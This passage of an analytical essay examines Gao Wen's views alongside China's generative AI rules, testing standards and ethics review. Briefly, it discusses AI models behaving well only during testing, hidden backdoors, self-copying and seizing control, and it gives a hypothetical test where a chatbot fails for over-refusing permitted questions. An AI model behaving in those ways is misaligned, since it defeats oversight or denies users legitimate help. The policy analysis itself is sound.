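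The AVS example also shows why people might worry about who writes the rules. Companies that help write a standard can steer it towards their own patents, and a laboratory that builds models could favour tests that its models pass. Gao's laboratory also has close commercial ties to Huawei, its main partner, which would benefit from an AI standard that suited Huawei's chips. According to Gao's slides, three of the laboratory's open-source events moved more than 70 models to MindSpore, Huawei's AI software, and one slide on working with Huawei's developers describes planting Huawei Cloud's technical influence in various industries.

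People who have never trained a large model would probably write poor standards for one, and few public bodies in China have the machines to test such models at scale. The laboratory also has less to gain than a company that sells its models. These are good reasons to give Gao's engineers a seat on the committee, but weaker reasons to let them judge the results, which a separate body could do on the laboratory's computers.

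### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Gao's February 2025 essay opens by quoting Xi's lead-goose phrase, which Gao repeated as a deputy in March. In support of it, he argues that AI will raise productivity in manufacturing, medicine, education and transport, and that the country that gets ahead will have more say in the world. His six recommendations cover key technologies and national platforms, the computing network, open source, industrial use, international exchange, and ethics.

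Safety comes under the last of these. Gao asks for better assessment of algorithmic discrimination and of risks to data security, privacy and intellectual property. He wants research into how large models work and how to control their risks, and he wants technical tools used to supervise them. But he also wants policy to stay flexible and leave room for development. These requests are reasonable, but none would prevent anyone from releasing a model.

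Gao also writes in the essay that the world is moving from weak to strong AI (强人工智能), the term in the Chinese title of the paper he co-authored in 2021, and that whoever achieves the breakthrough first will control future development. The 2021 paper warned that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default, whereas the danger in the essay is that another country gets there first. The two views are compatible, but a race makes that catastrophe harder to prevent. The setting may explain some of the change, since the essay appeared in a series on studying and implementing Xi Jinping Thought, where speculation about catastrophe would be unlikely.

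Gao was more direct about regulation in March 2026, when many Chinese users were rushing to install an open-source agent nicknamed the "lobster". The agent can take over a computer to carry out tasks. Economic Daily reports that Gao saw its popularity as a sign of China's growing ability to innovate. He said that agents needed technical norms and ethical constraints, and that regulators should neither leave new technology unchecked nor stifle it. He did not name specific constraints, such as a limit on what an agent may do without asking its user.

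In his keynote of September 2026, as Sun and Zheng summarise it, Gao made four proposals:

- **Iterative research.** Scientists should stop treating papers as the only goal and move back and forth between theory and use, across disciplines.
- **Funding reform.** Funders should combine quick grants, long-term support and prizes for solving set challenges, give leading scientists and mission-driven teams more freedom, and cut paperwork.
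- **A loop between research and manufacturing.** China should use its huge market and complete supply chains to take discoveries through engineering tests and into mass production.
- **National AI infrastructure for research.** The state should bring together computing clusters, scientific data and automated laboratories, so that AI can speed up work from analysing data to improving experiments.

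The last proposal extends the Cloud Brain model from training AI to doing science with it. The lack of any reported safety measure matters most here, because when an AI system chooses the next experiment and a robot carries it out, people have fewer chances to notice that the work has become dangerous, particularly in biology or chemistry. The funding reform raises a smaller worry, since a scientist might count ethics review among the paperwork to cut, though nothing in the summary suggests that Gao does.

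The same reform could help safety research, which needs sustained funding and rarely produces a product. Long-term grants would suit it better than challenge prizes, because a prize requires an agreed way to judge the winner. Researchers have one for video compression but are still looking for an equivalent for AI safety.

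## His views beside China's rules and the wider debate

The Cyberspace Administration and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures in July 2023. Gao does not appear to have commented on them publicly, so his views can only be compared with the rules. The Measures promote some of what he has campaigned for and leave out most of what he and his co-authors feared in 2021.

### Whom the Interim Measures bind

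Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there are exempt. The April 2023 draft was broader and would have given providers three months to retrain a model after discovering unlawful output. Regulators narrowed the scope and reduced the duties after public consultation, as Zou and Zhang (2025) describe in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*.

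Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property, get consent to use personal information and write clear rules for the people who label data. They are also responsible for what their models generate, as a publisher would be. Zou and Zhang call this a first in Chinese AI regulation. Providers also have a platform's duties to stop and remove illegal content, correct the model, report the incident and handle complaints. Article 4's list of banned content begins with incitement to subvert the state and includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods. The article also requires measures against discrimination.

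Article 17 also requires a security assessment and algorithm filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The provider gives regulators details of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment of the algorithm, and must update the filing within ten days of a change. Filing also applies to models other than chatbots. In November 2026 a robotics company completed Guangdong's generative AI filing for a general-purpose robot model, according to 南方网's *大湾区首家通用具身智能大模型完成备案* (2026).

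Article 6 promotes shared computing power, public platforms for training data and the orderly release of government data graded by sensitivity. It does not impose duties on companies or give anyone a right to computing time.

### What a chatbot must pass

The tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and is published in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but its stated purposes include supporting filing, so a company that wants to file has good reason to follow it.

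Before a company launches a text chatbot, testers need at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Seventeen risks concern banned political or violent content and discrimination, and each needs at least 50 questions. The other fourteen, such as leaking trade secrets or invading privacy, need at least 20 each. These minimums total 1,130, so testers can distribute the remaining 870 as they like. They also need 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so the chatbot can't avoid politics altogether.

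The results might look like this:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Chatbot's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 3,880 acceptable (97%): pass |
| Training text, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 98.5%: pass |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 930 acceptable (93%): pass |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 915 acceptable (91.5%): pass |
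| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%): pass |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 18 refused (6%): fail |

The chatbot fails the output test because it is too cautious. Three fewer unnecessary refusals would have been enough.

A chatbot can reach a 90 per cent pass mark for all risks together and still have a serious weakness in one of them. If 50 of the 2,000 questions cover one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The chatbot could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5 per cent.

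The standard also requires checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and a new assessment after each important update. These requirements partly meet the need for repeated testing that follows from the 2021 paper's argument. But the 31 risks do not include a model pursuing its own goals or behaving well only during testing. CSET's editors doubt that regulators can fully enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

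### Gao's positions against the clauses

| Interim Measures | Gao's nearest position | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2: exempts research not offered to the public | The 2021 paper wanted safeguards during research | Poor |
| Article 3: tolerant, prudent and graded regulation | Regulators should neither ignore new technology nor stifle it | Close |
| Articles 4, 9 and 14: control of content | Mind's output follows "Chinese core values" | Partial; he has said little about content |
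| Article 6: shared computing and public data | The Cloud Brain, the computing network and the data trust | Very close |
| Article 7: lawful data and consent | Programs train on private records without taking them away | Partial; secure access doesn't replace consent |
| Article 17: security assessment and filing | Better risk assessment and technical tools for supervision | Partial; he has set no pass mark |
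| No clause on loss of control | The AGI risks in the 2021 paper | None |

The match with Article 6 doesn't show that Gao influenced the text. His laboratory was building shared computers years before the Measures, and both the computers and the Measures probably follow the national AI plan of 2017. The 41 organisations that drafted the testing standard include Peking University and two of Peng Cheng Laboratory's partners, Huawei's cloud company and iFlytek, but not the laboratory itself.

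The research exemption matters more for a laboratory like his. If it trains a model and publishes the weights, and a company then builds a public chatbot on them, the company clearly has to meet the Measures, but the laboratory probably doesn't, as long as it offers no service of its own. Access through a programming interface would count as a service, but a download is harder to classify. The Measures might therefore not apply to a dangerous model until someone turned it into a product.

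### Ethics review before release

Ethics review covers some of that gap because it applies to research. In the ScienceNet headline of November 2023, Gao says that it safeguards technology for good. His phrase, 保驾护航, literally means escorting a ship or an emperor's carriage, which suggests that he expects review to help research proceed safely rather than stop it. His support was not surprising, because he is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, one of the ten bodies that had issued the new rules that September.

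*科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) requires an organisation working in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including technical, ethical and legal experts and someone from outside the organisation. It normally decides within 30 days of accepting an application, and two-thirds of those at the meeting must approve the project. The committee then checks on the project at least once a year and can suspend it.

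Seven kinds of research need a second expert review. Three of them can involve AI:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

For these, a provincial authority or the relevant ministry convenes a second review by at least five experts, none of them from the first committee. Two-thirds of the whole group must agree, and later checks take place at least every six months. A new language model from Gao's laboratory could well need this second review because it might influence public opinion. Its ability to find security flaws in software would not by itself put it on the list, a strange omission given how good models now are at finding them.

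Gao's reasons are easier to follow in a second 2021 paper, *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, from the same journal issue as the AGI paper. Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao (2021) call research the first line of defence because developers can correct faults in an algorithm before anyone depends on it. They want ethics to come first and guide choices, policy to balance safety with efficiency, and law to set the minimum. Gao is again the last author, so the wording may not be his, but the paper's caution about strict rules fits what he has said since.

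The authors worry that overly strict laws would discourage start-ups and small companies. For well-understood uses of AI, they suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under simplified rules while regulators control the risk. This is a sensible way to test a medical assistant in a few hospitals, for example. It would work less well for a model that can copy itself or attack other computers, because a failure might spread beyond the trial.

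They also propose ethics committees at national, industry and institutional levels, and say ordinary people should be able to join the debate, partly to keep experts from misjudging the risks. Under the narrower 2023 rules, anyone may complain about a breach, but no committee has to include a member of the public. The authors had also noticed that companies' ethics boards ran into trouble over who sat on them. That problem remains when a laboratory appoints the committee that reviews its work, even if the committee includes an outsider.

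The legal scholar Zhao Jingwu (2025), in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, complains that ethics review in China is often a formality. Zhao would make committees compulsory only for sensitive research and combine their findings with security risk assessments. The government has instead written separate rules for AI. Under MIIT's draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, organisations that create AI models were to set up a review committee or use an outside one. The government released a final trial version in April 2026, which China Daily's *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026) welcomed as a response to discrimination, deepfakes and autonomous decisions.

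### Other Chinese positions

Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is much more willing than Gao to slow AI development. He told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The 2021 AGI paper also warned of the danger but didn't call for a halt to development.

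Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance. He favours adaptive rules, arguing that AI changes faster than legislation and that companies know more about their systems than regulators do. Gao similarly speaks of flexible policy. But Xue also stresses countries' obligations to one another, and in 2024 he co-wrote a paper in *Science* with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that urged large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Gao has asked for research into controlling large models without saying how much should be spent on it.

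Gao is more directly comparable to the heads of other state-backed laboratories, such as his co-author Huang Tiejun, who has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In March 2024, Huang joined Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in signing a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Huang expects AGI to come, which gives him a practical reason to agree on limits early.

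Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. He calls this the "45-degree law", after the diagonal on a graph of one against the other. He reasons that investment has gone overwhelmingly into capability and that developers can't easily add safety at the end. In July 2025 his laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Peng Cheng Laboratory does not seem to have published anything similar. It mainly supplies computing power, which may partly explain the difference, but it has also trained its own large models.

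Gao does not seem to have signed the Beijing statement, the 2025 call on superintelligence or any similar international appeal. This does not show that he opposes them. He put his name to a warning of catastrophe in 2021, and the organisers of the appeals may never have asked him to sign. As the director of a state laboratory under American sanctions, he might also avoid such documents whatever he thinks of them.

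Gao disagrees about open models with Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a scholar closer to the official line. In *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理*, Liao (2026) lists open models among the cheap ways terrorists and criminal gangs can obtain AI. Liao also complains that rich countries monopolise the technology, a problem that open models help to reduce. Gao has emphasised that benefit and said much less about the danger.

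Fang Binxing's rules are closer to something a regulator could enforce. Besides limiting upgrades and permissions, Fang would let an AI make its own plans but not rewrite its final goal, and use resources but not set up a cycle of acquiring more. These limits would suit the action rules that Gao and his co-authors sketched in 2021, though testers would still have to work out how to detect a changed goal.

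### How fast to legislate

Some Chinese scholars think a hasty AI law would do more harm than good. Wang Liming, a leading civil lawyer whom Zou and Zhang cite, thinks the greatest danger for China is falling behind in technology. Caixin reports that Gong Ke prefers agile governance and ethical rules built into engineering design, an approach close to the one in Gao's ethics paper.

Rules may also become outdated as the technology changes. Qin Ruibiao (2024), in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, argues that even the Interim Measures rest on ideas from before large models, such as risk grading, platform responsibility and algorithmic transparency. A single large model, however, can support many different products and develop abilities that nobody planned. Regulators can revise interim rules in months, as they showed in 2023, while a national law usually takes years. But interim rules accumulate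 and overlap, and a company may find it hard to tell which of them applies.

Official thinking about risk has since moved closer to the 2021 paper. TC260, the committee that also prepared the testing standard, warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) that AI might copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. It recommends registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning ability and protecting them, starting at the design stage. Unlike the Interim Measures, these recommendations could apply to a model before its release. But the framework doesn't quantify the threshold or set a penalty, and its remedies for this group of risks are mostly data filtering, output checks and emergency controls.

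Binding rules have followed more slowly. Since September 2025, a dedicated regulation has required providers to label AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, supports AI research and computing infrastructure and calls for stronger ethics rules and risk monitoring, a combination that fits Gao's own views. On 3 November 2026, the state economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

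Gao's ethics paper suggests what kind of law he might support. He and his co-authors wanted legislation to guide a technology early on, constrain it as it develops and intervene later. That approach works if harm builds up gradually and regulators have time to respond, but the AGI paper in the same issue warned of a change too fast for people to follow. A law requiring safety tests during training, above a fixed level of computing power, would respond to that warning. It might also apply to models trained on his laboratory's machines.
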